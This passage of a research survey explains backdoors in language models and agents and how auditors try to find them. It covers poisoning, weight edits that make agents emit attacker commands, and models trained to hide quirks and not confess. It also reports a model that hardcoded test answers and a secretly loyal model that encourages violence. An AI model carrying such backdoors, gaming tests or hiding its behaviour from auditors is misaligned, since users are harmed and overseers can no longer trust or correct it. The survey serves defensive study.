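where "task" is 1 if the prompt asks for a list of numbers and "trigger" is 1 if it mentions Michael. In every poisoned example both are 1, so the data only require that a + b = 1. According to the regression model, training then attributes the German to the task, which makes a close to 1 and b close to 0. If Michael later asks for a short story, the task is 0 and the trigger is 1, so the tendency is just b, and he gets an answer in English.

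The clean examples have the same task but no Michael and no German, so a must be 0. The poisoned examples still require a + b = 1, so b must be 1, and now Michael gets his story in German. The expense records would have the same problem if every claim with a receipt also had a manager's approval, because nobody could tell which document had mattered until some claims had only one.

An auditor who tested a suspicious dataset by training a model on it alone could therefore wrongly conclude that it was harmless. The effect depends on clean examples that resemble the poisoned ones, since unrelated data weakened the backdoor, and on a minimum number of poisoned examples. The language models tested were small. The poison isn't always inactive by itself, since Gemma learned to answer in German from 100,000 poisoned examples without any clean data.

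Two changes to a program can also look harmless separately but create a vulnerability together. Reviewers can read the merged program, though, while the combination of two datasets only takes effect in the weights.

### Changes to a finished model

An attacker who can overwrite the weights file doesn't need to touch the training data, so screening that data won't help. Pogorelec (2026), in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, lists a compromised account, development pipeline or storage system as ways to get that access. An attacker without that access can alter a copy of an open-weight model and publish it. Many people run compressed or fine-tuned copies uploaded by strangers instead of the original release, so an altered copy has a reasonable chance of finding users.

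In a 2023 demonstration called PoisonGPT, the security company Mithril Security edited an open-weight model, GPT-J-6B, to state one particular falsehood and uploaded it to Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. The edited model still performed normally on standard benchmarks.

Planting a command in an agent can do more harm than planting a wrong fact, because a computer may then execute the command. *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study of an attack called Lazarus, found that very small changes are enough to make an agent produce a command of the attacker's choice. In Nemotron-Terminal-8B, a model built for terminal work, the researchers changed seven of more than 12,000 neurons in one layer, using 23 example sessions. An AI agent, Claude Code, discovered the core idea on its own in February 2026, and the researchers developed and tested it over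 the following months.

The altered model produced the planted command in at least 98.8% of test sessions that contained the trigger, and in none of the more than 2,000 sessions without it. The attack was less reliable on a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, where changing six neurons gave a success rate of 51.0% with 23 example sessions and 83.7% with about 2,400.

Zeng and colleagues tested ordinary performance on the Qwen model, so the following scores come from a different model than the 98.8%. They made two altered versions of Qwen, one that responds to a trigger in the user's request and one that responds to a trigger in text that appears during the task.

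| Test without the trigger | Original Qwen3.6-27B | Trigger in the request | Trigger during the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025, competition mathematics | 61.7% | 57.5% | 60.4% |
| AIME 2026, competition mathematics | 65.8% | 65.4% | 65.8% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, tasks completed | 41 of 88 | 37 of 88 | 37 of 88 |

Each task was attempted only once, so a difference of four tasks could well be due to chance. Even if the difference is real, someone who had downloaded only the altered model would have no reason to suspect anything.

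The researchers measured these attack rates on recorded sessions, by checking whether the model would predict the command at that point. They didn't let triggered agents carry on freely, so 98.8% isn't the rate at which an attacker would succeed in practice. The damage would also depend on the agent's permissions. One short command could do a lot of harm if the agent has access to passwords and the internet, but much less if it doesn't.

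Banerjee and Aarne consider data poisoning the main route for attacks on leading models and give other routes a lower priority. That still makes sense for an outsider, who can edit a web page but not a company's weights. But for an insider, or anyone who redistributes open-weight models, Lazarus suggests that editing the weights directly is easier, since it takes very little computing power and no control over the training data.

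### False alarms when altered models are rare

The Lazarus changes leave unusual patterns in the weights, unlike the provably undetectable backdoors that cryptographers have constructed in theory. Zeng and colleagues used these patterns to build a detector that doesn't need a copy of the original model. It flagged 32 of 35 altered models (91.4%) and wrongly flagged 3 of 31 clean ones (9.7%).

Two language models also inspected the weights of 114 altered and 103 clean models directly. GPT-6 Astra correctly judged 73% of the altered models to be tampered with. It wrongly flagged one clean model and gave no verdict on the other 102. Claude Opus 5.5 gave verdicts more readily, and correctly identified 96 of the clean models, but it also judged 47 of the altered ones to be clean.

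A detection rate of 91.4% sounds good enough for a site that hosts models to scan everything it has. Whether it is depends on how many of the models are altered. Suppose 100 out of 100,000 are. The detector finds about 91 of them and misses 9. It also flags 9.7% of the 99,900 clean models, which is about 9,700. The chance that a flagged model really is altered is therefore

91 / (91 + 9,700) ≈ 0.9%

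or less than one in a hundred. The site would have to investigate nearly 9,800 models to find the 91, and the owners of the other 9,700 would have good reason to be annoyed.

For half of the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.09%, roughly a hundredth of its current value. A test on 31 clean models is too small to show a rate that low. It also gives only a rough estimate of the current rate, since 3 false alarms in 31 are compatible with a true rate from about 2% to 26%. Virus scanners have the same problem with ordinary programs, because most files are harmless.

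The detector is more useful where altered models are more common. If a company suspects that someone tampered with one of its ten models, an alarm narrows the search a great deal. The detector could also serve as a quick first check before a slower one. But the researchers built and tested it on one type of alteration to three base models, so it may not detect other types, and an attacker who knows which patterns it relies on could try to avoid them. Pogorelec quotes Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the Lazarus researchers, as saying that reliable detection requires comparing a model with its original weights.

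### Attacks outside research

In all the experiments above, researchers planted the behaviour themselves, mostly using harmless stand-ins such as German answers or gibberish. These demonstrations show what an attacker could do, but not how often such attacks happen.

Banerjee and Aarne write that such attacks "are already happening in the wild", citing a case from 2025 as their example. A security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. The text worked as a backdoor that let users get around the model's safety rules. This case is much more realistic than a laboratory experiment, because one person with no access to the company affected a widely used model through the public web. But Pliny was demonstrating a weakness, and Banerjee and Aarne don't report that anyone was harmed.

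Microsoft has not seen attackers use Lazarus, according to both Pogorelec and Kobie (2026), in *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*. This covers only one technique and one company's observations.

None of these works documents backdoored weights causing harm outside research. This is less reassuring than it would be for most attacks, because a backdoor is meant to go unnoticed. If an agent with a planted trigger leaked a password, the victim would probably first suspect a prompt injection, a stolen login or an ordinary model error, and might never examine the weights.

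## Checking where a model came from and how it is run

Someone who suspects a model can check, before searching its weights, whether the file is the one the developer released and whether the developer made it the way they describe. Neither check requires guessing what a trigger might be. For software, there is a good way to do both.

### Rebuilding a program from its source

Most people who use open-source software install a ready-made binary, and few know whether it came from the published source code. Reproducible Builds' *Definitions* defines a build as reproducible if anyone with the same source code, build environment and instructions can recreate exactly the same file.

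The developer records which compiler, libraries and settings produced the binary so that an outsider can set up the same environment, compile the source and compare the result with the released file bit by bit. Outsiders usually compare hashes, which are short fingerprints calculated from the files. Changing even one bit of a file changes its hash.

A build that nobody has tampered with can still fail this test, for example because the compiler writes the current time into the binary. Levsen (2026), in *reproduce.debian.net*, lists timestamps and the names of build folders as the most common causes. After more than a decade of work on such problems, rebuilds matched 97.2% of the packages for ordinary 64-bit PCs in the next release of Debian, a widely used version of Linux. Debian's release managers announced in *bits from the release team* (2026) that they now block new packages that nobody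 can reproduce and existing packages that stop being reproducible. Older packages that never passed can stay for now.

A match shows only that the binary came from the source. As Levsen points out, insecure software is still insecure if it builds reproducibly.

### Attacks that reading the source would miss

In the lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, described a backdoor that doesn't appear in any source code. He altered a compiler so that whenever it compiled the Unix login program, it added a second password that he knew. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have noticed this, so he also made the compiler add both alterations whenever it compiled its own source. He then needed to compile this version only once, install the binary and delete the alterations from the source. After that, the source of both programs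 was clean, but the compiler kept reinserting the backdoor.

A reproducible build doesn't catch this attack if everyone rebuilds with the same altered compiler, because they will all get the same altered binary. *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2010) showed how a second compiler can expose it. Suppose an auditor distrusts compiler A, which compiled itself. The auditor compiles A's source with a trusted compiler, B. The result won't match A's binary, because different compilers translate code differently, but it should do the same job. The auditor then uses it to compile A's source again. If A hasn't been altered, this second result should match A's binary bit for bit. Wheeler proved that the method works under stated assumptions and demonstrated it on GCC, a large compiler in industrial use.

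The 2024 backdoor in xz, a compression program, relied on a difference between the project's public repository and its release archives. Malka (2025), in *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor*, describes how a maintainer using the name Jia Tan worked on the project for three years, gained its trust and inserted the backdoor. On some Linux systems, the remote login program ssh loads xz's library, so the backdoor would have let an attacker run commands on other people's machines. Most of the harmful code was in the repository, disguised as test files. The lines that activated it were only in the release archives, which many Linux distributions used to build the program.

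Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, reported noticing that ssh logins used too much processor time, which led him to a backdoor that no reviewer had found by reading the code. In one test, a failed login took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3.

Rebuilding xz from the release archive would have reproduced the backdoor. Malka therefore proposes building it twice, once from the archive and once from the repository, and comparing the binaries. Since xz builds reproducibly, a mismatch would have been suspicious. Comparing the source files works less well, because release archives often contain extra files for good reasons. Malka's check would still have missed a backdoor entirely in the repository, so somebody also has to read the code.

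### Why the same check fails for large models

The equivalent check for a language model would be to retrain it on the published data and compare the weights, but very few organisations could afford to do this for a leading model.

Even an honest developer would probably fail the test. Computers usually store weights as floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of digits, so the result of an addition can depend on the order in which the numbers are added. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. If it adds 0.004 to 1.00, it rounds 1.004 to 1.00, and adding another 0.004 gives 1.00 again. But if it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and adding that to 1.00 gives 1.008, which rounds to 1.01.

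Different chips group additions differently. In *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*, Möller, Imgrund and colleagues (2026) ran the same calculation on two Nvidia chips. The exact answer was 1, but the A100 gave 0.99999994 and the H100 gave 0.99999905. Each training step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so tiny differences can build up over thousands of steps.

A perfect match would also prove less than it does for software. It would show that the weights came from the data, but the data is too large to read and could still contain a few hundred poisoned documents. Zingg and colleagues add that finding the poison wouldn't show who was responsible, since the developer may have collected it from the web without knowing. Some developers publish only a list of web addresses instead of the data, and whoever controls those pages can change them later.

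An attacker can poison a model by manipulating the order of its training data. Zingg and colleagues suggest that developers could publish a hash of the whole dataset, then use a public source of random numbers to select and order the data. This would limit a dishonest developer's control, but outsiders would still need evidence that the training run had used that selection.

### Substitutes for retraining

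Researchers have proposed several ways to check a model's origin without simply repeating the whole training run and hoping for a match.

| Method | What a successful check shows | Main cost | Largest demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash and signature | The file is the one the developer published | Very small | Works at any size |
| Proof-of-learning | Recorded stages of training fit together approximately | Repeating parts of the training | Not reliable enough for leading models |
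| Zero-knowledge proof of training | The stated training method produced the weights from the committed data | 882 seconds per training step | 10.1 million weights |
| Verifiable training | The published data and code produce exactly these weights | Slower training, which auditors must then repeat | About 1 billion weights |
| Attested training | Secure hardware ran the stated code on the stated data | Special hardware and trust in its maker | Small models and fine-tuning |

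A developer who publishes a hash lets users check that they downloaded the right file. If the developer also signs the hash with a secret key, users can check who published it. These checks would expose an altered copy uploaded by a stranger, as with PoisonGPT, if users compared it with the original. Zingg and colleagues note that not all users do. But if an insider altered the weights before the release, the hash and signature would still be valid. A hash also doesn't help people who use a model through a company's servers, because they never receive the file.

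In proof-of-learning, the developer saves intermediate versions of the model during training and records the data used between them. An auditor repeats the training between some of these versions and checks that the results are close to the saved ones. The auditor has to allow for small differences caused by hardware, which gives a dishonest developer some room to fake a record. Zingg and colleagues consider the method too fragile to rely on.

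A zero-knowledge proof lets an auditor verify that a calculation is correct without seeing the private numbers in it, which would suit companies that want to keep their weights and data secret. The proof is easy to check but extremely slow to produce. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compares several systems, including Kaizen, which needed 882 seconds to prove one training step of an image network with 10.1 million weights. At that rate, proving a run of 100,000 steps would take about 2.8 years. The auditor could check Kaizen's proof in 130 milliseconds.

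Proving only the fine-tuning is more realistic. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) restricts the changes to a small set of added weights and reports 16.8 seconds per step in its less demanding setting, or about 47 hours for 10,000 steps. A laptop can check the final proof in under a fifth of a second. However, the proof doesn't cover the original model, which might already contain a backdoor.

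Liang and colleagues reach models with 13 billion weights by proving a model's test score rather than how it was trained, despite the phrase "proof of training" in their paper's title. The developer first commits to the weights, so that any later change would be detected. The auditor then chooses test texts, and the developer proves how well the committed model scored on them. The researchers estimate from measurements of the separate operations that the proof takes 131 seconds for the largest model. This procedure stops a developer from preparing for the test or secretly submitting a better model. However, a model with a backdoor would get the same good score as long as the auditor's texts didn't contain the trigger. Liang and colleagues themselves warn against reading such a certificate as a guarantee of safety or origin.

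*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) describes a way for an auditor to reproduce a training run on a different type of chip. The developer calculates with extra digits, rounds the results and records rounding decisions for the auditor to follow. This gave identical results on three types of Nvidia chip when training an image network with 23 million weights and when fine-tuning a language model with 117 million.

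*OPEN-1B* (2026) extends exact reproducibility to the complete pretraining of a model with about a billion weights. Its developers published the data, a hash for every step and a saved model every 100 steps. Anyone can repeat any step on an ordinary computer and should get exactly the same result. Making training reproducible slowed the core matrix calculations to several times their usual duration. Partly for this reason, the developers used about a tenth as much training text as a comparable model, OLMo 2 1B, and their model scored worse on benchmarks.

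This shows that developers can avoid random hardware differences if they accept the overhead. Checking the whole run still takes a lot of work. Suppose a run has 1,000 stretches of 100 steps each, and the developer cheated in one stretch. An auditor who repeats ten stretches at random has a 1% chance of including that one, and would need to repeat 950 for a 95% chance. But volunteers can divide the work, and because the results should match exactly, a single mismatch is strong evidence that something is wrong.

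Attested training avoids the repetition by running the training in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that other software on the machine can't read or alter. The hardware hashes the training code when it loads and signs the hash with a key the manufacturer has certified. The training code then adds hashes of the data and the finished weights to a signed report. Users can check these hashes against the published files.

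With attested training, people checking a model no longer have to trust the developer's description, but they do have to trust the chip manufacturer and assume that nobody has broken into the chip's protected area. Zingg and colleagues expect the current size limits to ease now that some graphics chips also offer this protection. That may make attested training the most promising of these methods for leading models, since nobody has to repeat the training. However, a model trained on poisoned data would still receive a valid certificate.

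### Why identical weights can behave differently

A model's behaviour can depend on the machine that runs it, even if the user has the right file and knows exactly how the developer trained it.

The rounding differences between chips rarely change an answer by accident, but Möller and colleagues showed that an attacker can exploit them by altering an image model so that it classifies a chosen picture differently on different Nvidia chips. This worked more than 94% of the time for every pair of devices except one, where both devices produced identical numbers. The altered models kept a median of 99.8% of their original performance. The attack became unreliable when it targeted more than four pictures in one model, so it is better suited to specific targets than to causing widespread errors.

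The security company CertiK demonstrated a similar effect in a language model that could use tools. In *Weight2Shell* (2026), its researchers sent the same greeting to the model on two machines whose weight files had matching hashes. The model opened the calculator program on a Mac but only replied politely on an Nvidia A100. This shows that an audit on one kind of machine may not apply to another. However, it is a single demonstration by a company that sells security services, and it doesn't show how reliable such an attack would be.

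Malicious code can also behave differently on different machines. The xz backdoor installed itself only on certain Linux systems, and Freund found that it seemed to detect some debugging tools. But those conditions were written in the code, where an analyst could find them, whereas CertiK's model contained no check for the type of device.

Quantisation, which stores weights with fewer digits to save memory, is a more common reason for a change in behaviour. Suppose we round the expense model's weights (2, 2 and −1/250) to multiples of one step, chosen so that the largest weight is at the top of the range. With 16 bits per weight, the limit for a claim with one document falls from 500 to about 496. With 8 bits, the step is about 0.016, so the last weight rounds to zero. The model then ignores the amount and approves a claim of any size if it has a receipt.

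Real quantisation methods avoid such a crude error by using different steps for different groups of weights. Still, testing the original model doesn't test the quantised copy, and an attacker could look for weights that behave well before rounding and badly after it. The copy also has a different hash from the original, but if the rounding follows a fixed rule, users can repeat it on the original weights and compare the results, much as they would rebuild a program. Similarly, the proofs by Liang and colleagues cover a copy of the model with its weights rounded to integers, so they don't necessarily hold for the original.

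A fault in the computer's memory can change a model after it has passed every check. One bit of each floating-point number stores its sign. If that bit flips in the expense model's last weight, −1/250 becomes +1/250, and the model approves every claim, including those with no documents. The file on the disk hasn't changed, so its hash still matches.

Most flipped bits in a large network do little harm, because each weight contributes only a small part of the result. But some bits determine a number's size, and in the common 32-bit format, flipping one of them can turn 0.004 into more than 10³⁶. A flipped bit can also corrupt a program, for example by changing a limit of 500 to 244. Error-correcting memory repairs most isolated flips in both cases, and an operator can also hash the weights in memory from time to time to check for changes.

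### Malicious code in a model file

A downloaded model often includes ordinary code, such as scripts that load the model or its data, as well as weights. Some file formats can also contain instructions that run as soon as someone opens the file. An attacker can use either to take over a computer before the model has processed any input. Zingg and colleagues cite research that found malicious loading scripts in some models on Hugging Face.

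This is a conventional software problem with conventional solutions. Scanners can search the files for suspicious instructions, reviewers can read the scripts, and developers can use a format that stores only numbers. None of this detects a backdoor in the weights. For instance, an agent altered with the Lazarus technique can come in a file that contains only numbers. The harmful command doesn't exist until the model writes it, so a scanner could catch it only by checking the agent's output.

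## Auditing by testing behaviour

Even a model with a complete and accurate record of its training can contain faults, so an auditor also has to run it and see what it does. Software testers do the same with programs, but they can measure how much of the code their tests have reached. There is no equally useful measure for a neural network.

### Test coverage

Suppose a tester checks the expense program with four claims, one for each combination of documents. A coverage tool, which records which lines ran and which way each condition went, would show that these claims ran every line. If someone had added the "blue heron" backdoor, the tool would show that the backdoor's condition was never true. The tester wouldn't need to guess the secret phrase, because the report would point to the line that contains it.

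Many fuzzers use code coverage to choose their inputs. When a generated input reaches code that no earlier input had reached, the fuzzer keeps it and tries variations on it, so its tests gradually get deeper into the program.

Coverage is mainly useful for finding what nobody has tested. A program can have full coverage and still be wrong. If the programmer had typed 5,000 instead of 500 in the receipt branch, a test claim for 100 would still run that line and pass.

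Line coverage is nearly useless for a network because each layer typically performs the same multiplications and additions on every input, so a single test runs almost all the code. Researchers have tried measuring neuron coverage instead, counting a neuron as covered once a test raises its activation above a chosen level. The expense model has only one neuron, and a test with any approved claim covers it. The same test would still pass if training had set the limit at 520 or 5,000.

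In a larger network, the output depends on which neurons are active together. A few dozen tests might switch on each of a hundred neurons at least once, but those neurons have 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) possible on/off combinations, and a backdoor can depend on one that no test produced. A program with a hundred separate conditions can have just as many paths, also too many to test. But the programmer wrote each condition in the code, so a tester who finds one that no test triggered can read what it does.

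### What it means to pass every test

Without a good measure of coverage, an auditor can still use statistics. Suppose a model fails on a fraction p of inputs, and the auditor draws n inputs independently at random. The chance that none of them fails is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect result, we set that chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

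When p is small, the solution is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So after n tests without a failure, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3/n.

After 1,000 clean tests, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.3%. For a service that answers a million requests a day, that could still mean 3,000 failures a day. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes about three million clean tests. The same arithmetic applies to testing a program, but someone who can read the program's code can also use it as evidence.

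The bound holds only for inputs drawn in the same way as the tests, and attackers choose their inputs deliberately. In the expense program with the backdoor, the failure rate is practically zero on ordinary claims but 100% on claims from the person who knows the phrase. A bound of 0.3% based on ordinary claims would be correct, but it wouldn't protect the company from losing money to that person.

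### Looking for an unknown trigger

An auditor could try to find the phrase by brute force. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000⁵ sequences of five tokens, or about 3 × 10²³. Testing them all at a billion per second would take about ten million years. A trigger can also be longer than five tokens, or be a topic or a date. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) conclude in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* that no fixed set of tests can reliably uncover such backdoors.

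The auditor's position is somewhat better than this number suggests. Most token sequences are gibberish, and an attacker may prefer a natural phrase. A badly trained backdoor also activates without its trigger. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, taught a model with 7 billion weights to give a planted reply to a fixed phrase. After about 1,000 training examples, the model also gave that reply to 21% of inputs without the phrase, which any tester would notice. After 16,000 examples, the rate fell to 1%.

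An auditor can also check each answer as the model gives it, which is when an attacker has to use the trigger. *When Explanations Betray Backdoors* (Liu and Zou, 2026) tests this on language models that sort texts into categories, such as toxic and harmless. The auditor asks the model for a category and a short summary of its reasons, then measures how much of the summary's wording comes from the text. If a trigger has forced the category, the summary often has little to do with the text.

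When set to flag about 5% of clean inputs, this check outperformed every other detector in the comparison across two models, five datasets and four types of attack. But an attacker who knows about the check can also train the model to produce a convincing summary. Liu and Zou added more questions to catch this, which helped but didn't fully solve the problem.

### AuditBench

Auditors usually talk to the model, form suspicions and follow them up, rather than trying random strings. Increasingly, they get another language model to investigate for them. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) measures how well such an automated investigator works with different tools.

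The benchmark consists of 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. For example, one model always flatters the user, another gives only positive feedback to people from Anthropic, and a third subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions. Several of these behaviours appear in ordinary conversation and none needs a secret password, so they should be easier to find than a well-made backdoor.

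Sheshadri and colleagues implanted each behaviour in two ways. Some models learned from 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. Others learned from 40,000 invented documents describing how evaluators had discovered the behaviour in a fictional model called PRISM-4. The researchers then told every model that it was PRISM-4.

Many models readily admitted their behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them not to. They either fine-tuned the models on answers with the admissions removed or used a method called KTO, which also uses the original confessions as examples to avoid. Combining fourteen behaviours with two ways of implanting them and two ways of suppressing confessions produced 56 models.

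The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. It questioned the target until it had written 25,000 tokens and then made ten guesses about the target's behaviour. A run counted as a success if another language model judged that any of the ten matched the real behaviour. The researchers made 16 runs for each target in each of 13 configurations, one with ordinary chat alone and 12 that each added a different tool.

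Three of the tools change how the investigator prompts the model. In prefilling, the investigator writes the start of an answer and the model continues it. In user sampling, the model writes the user's message instead of its own. In text completion, the model continues raw text without any chat format. Each also comes in a "scaffolded" version, in which a helper model writes up to 100 varied prompts and returns all the results at once. Another tool supplies transcripts of conversations that Petri, an automated auditor, has already held with the target model. The other five are white-box tools, which read or alter the model's activations.

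| Tool added to ordinary chat | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Plain prefilling, user sampling or text completion | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Petri transcripts | 30.9% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Steering the activations towards honesty (white-box) | 22.3% |

The white-box tools helped on only one of the four groups of models, those that had learned from documents and had the simpler training against confessing. They raised the average success rate on that group from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models that had learned from conversations and had the same training against confessing, the success rate was about 34% with or without the tools. On the KTO models, the tools made the investigator slightly worse, by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points on average. Steering towards honesty did the most harm, because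 the steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have and the investigator pursued those false confessions.

The best tool's 58.0% success rate also depends heavily on how the researchers trained the models. That tool, scaffolded text completion, succeeded on 86.6% and 82.6% of runs in the two groups trained on documents. The four groups are the same size, so it must have averaged only about 31% on the models trained on conversations. On the hardest group, which combined conversations with KTO, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine of the twelve did worse.

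A model trained on raw documents about its own behaviour will probably reproduce some of that material when asked to continue raw text. A bad habit that a developer trains in by accident won't normally come with 40,000 documents describing it, so the lower figures may be the better guide to real audits. But Sheshadri and colleagues say nobody knows which group most closely resembles future models.

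Auditors need to know how often an investigator would wrongly flag a clean model. The benchmark doesn't measure this, because every model in it has a planted behaviour and the investigator is instructed to find one. However, a stronger investigator than Haiku 4.5 might well make better use of the same tools.

### Why useful tools didn't always help

Sheshadri and colleagues also scored the tools without the investigator, by checking whether their output contained strong evidence of the hidden behaviour or was enough for a model to guess it in one step. Tools that did well on these tests didn't necessarily help in a full investigation.

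The investigator sometimes didn't use the tools available to it. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the investigator never tried it. This explains much of the advantage of scaffolding, which produces a large batch of varied prompts from a single request.

In other cases, the tool distracted the investigator. Investigators that read the Petri summaries questioned the model only about a third as often as those with ordinary chat. They were better at recognising a model that gives in to users who are wrong (41 successes out of 64, compared with 17), but worse at recognising one that withholds information to protect animals (37, compared with 60).

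The investigator could also fail to understand the evidence it had. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing in the expected answers to the tests. A sparse autoencoder, a white-box tool that picks out recognisable features in a model's activations, found features for the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the investigator responded with generic questions about puzzles and coding. The tool was more helpful with a model that criticised AI regulation. The investigator succeeded in 1 of 16 runs without it, 8 with it and 15 with scaffolded text completion.

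The researchers found one fault that nobody had planted, and it was common enough for testing to work well on it. When they scanned 11,060 transcripts, they noticed that some KTO models continued past the end of their answer and wrote the user's reply. The cause was a bug in the training data, where on average 11.2% of the examples had a user's message in place of the model's answer. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the affected models and reran all the experiments. In the worst model, the share of flagged responses fell from 66.3% to 0.6%, and the remaining ones were false alarms.

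### Models with a secret loyalty

Lamerton and Roger studied a much rarer behaviour. They trained three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 to be secretly loyal to one politician. If a user expressed extreme views and wanted to act on them in that politician's favour, the model encouraged the user, even towards violence. It was supposed to refuse if the user was less extreme or supported a different politician.

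After training, the models showed the loyalty in about 70% of new conversations that met both conditions. They showed it in at most 2.5% of conversations without the extreme views and at most 1% of conversations about another politician.

The researchers then audited the models with five prompting techniques, including direct questions, prefilled answers and letting the model write the user's messages. They varied how much the auditor knew in advance. The table shows how often the model revealed its loyalty. Each figure is based on 150 responses.

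| What the auditor knows | 1.5 billion weights | 7 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Also what activates the loyalty | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| The politician, but not what activates the loyalty | 4.7% | 3.3% | 6.0% |
| Both | 4.7% | 13.3% | 16.7% |

If the 150 responses had been independent, finding no detections would put the true detection rate below about 2% by the 3/n rule. But they came from 50 prompts, each used three times. The researchers also wrote the prompts themselves, so the bound applies only to similar prompts, and a cleverer auditor might do better.

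Petri, which holds whole conversations instead of asking set questions, didn't trigger the loyalty either until it was given the politician's identity. Even with full information, its results were hard to interpret. The smallest trained model gave loyal-looking responses in 40% of 20 conversations, but the same model without the training did so in 70%. A weak model may go along with an extremist just because it is bad at refusing. To establish loyalty to a particular person, an auditor has to compare the responses with those for other politicians.

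An auditor could do this systematically by trying every plausible politician with every plausible condition. Testing 200 politicians with 50 conditions, at 20 conversations for each pair, would take 200,000 conversations and would work only if the right pair was on the list. Lamerton and Roger consider even a moderately broad search too expensive.

Testing might still find such a loyalty. It appeared in 70% of the conversations that recreated the situation that triggers it, so an auditor who happened to hold a few of these would probably have noticed something, but it is hard to know which conversations to hold. Most of the set prompts instead asked the model about its loyalty, and models can fail to report a behaviour that they readily show.

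### Whether auditors need access to the weights

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors should be able to inspect a model's weights and activations and to fine-tune it. It compares black-box auditing to judging software without being able to read or modify its source code. A finite number of queries can reveal failures but can't guarantee that there are none, and the result depends on which inputs the auditor thought of. Queries alone also can't distinguish the model's behaviour from the effects of any filters around it, or show how to correct a fault.

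They argue that white-box access makes each part of the work easier. An auditor can calculate which changes to an input will do most damage, as in the image attacks described earlier, instead of searching by trial and error. Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that safety training has only suppressed. Activations can also provide evidence that something is absent. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model tailors its answers to the user's politics. If no classifier can predict from the activations whether the user has claimed to be liberal or conservative, the model probably isn't using that information. This is better evidence than any number of even-handed answers, as long as the classifiers were good enough to detect the information if it was there.

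*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues for black-box access because queries show how the system behaves, the same method works on any kind of model, and the risk is lower than with deeper access. But it presents black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and leaves open when auditors need more, so the two papers are compatible.

The AuditBench results are harder to reconcile with Casper and colleagues' claim that access to a model's internals allows much more scrutiny. If the claim is right, we would expect one of the five white-box tools to perform best, but the best tools were black-box ones.

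This result is evidence against the white-box tools of the time more than against access to the weights. An auditor with the weights can still use every black-box tool, so access can't make a sensible auditor worse off. Ordinary chat, which scored 35.5% in AuditBench, is roughly what most companies' interfaces allow. The three best tools, prefilling, user sampling and text completion, need more control over the model's input. An outside auditor restricted to a normal interface might not have been able to use them, even though they are black-box by definition.

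Fine-tuning, which AuditBench didn't include among its tools, has since given better results. *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a small set of extra weights that makes a model report its own hidden behaviour. The researchers trained these weights on hundreds of models with known behaviours, then attached them to the AuditBench models. The investigator succeeded in 59% of runs, compared with 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best earlier white-box tool. (These baselines differ from AuditBench's current figures, so the 59% isn't comparable with the 58.0% above.)

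The method isn't dependable yet. When Kutsyk and Zieliński tried it on seven other hidden behaviours, the share of correct reports ranged from 100% to zero. Where it failed, the reports consistently described behaviours the model didn't have. An auditor with only the report couldn't easily tell whether it was correct. Their own version gave at least some correct reports for all seven behaviours, but it requires the data used to fine-tune the model.

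A different method compares how quickly models learn a suspected behaviour. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026), the auditor fine-tunes a model on blatant examples of the behaviour, updating only a small, random share of the trainable weights. A model that already has the behaviour tends to learn from these examples faster than one that doesn't.

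Kane and colleagues trained five pairs of small models, each with one clean model and one that misbehaved only when its instructions implied that nobody was checking. Ten prompting attacks failed to distinguish the two, but fine-tuning 5% of the weights distinguished them in all five pairs. Fine-tuning also distinguished the Qwen3-14B versions of seven AuditBench models from the original Qwen. Those seven had been trained on conversations and with KTO, the combination on which AuditBench's tools did worst.

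This supports Casper and colleagues on fine-tuning, but the auditor must already suspect the behaviour and have something to compare the model with. Kane and colleagues chose the seven models partly because the models showed their behaviours clearly, and they haven't established how often the method gives false alarms or misses a behaviour. The method may not require seeing the weights, since a company could offer this kind of fine-tuning through its servers.

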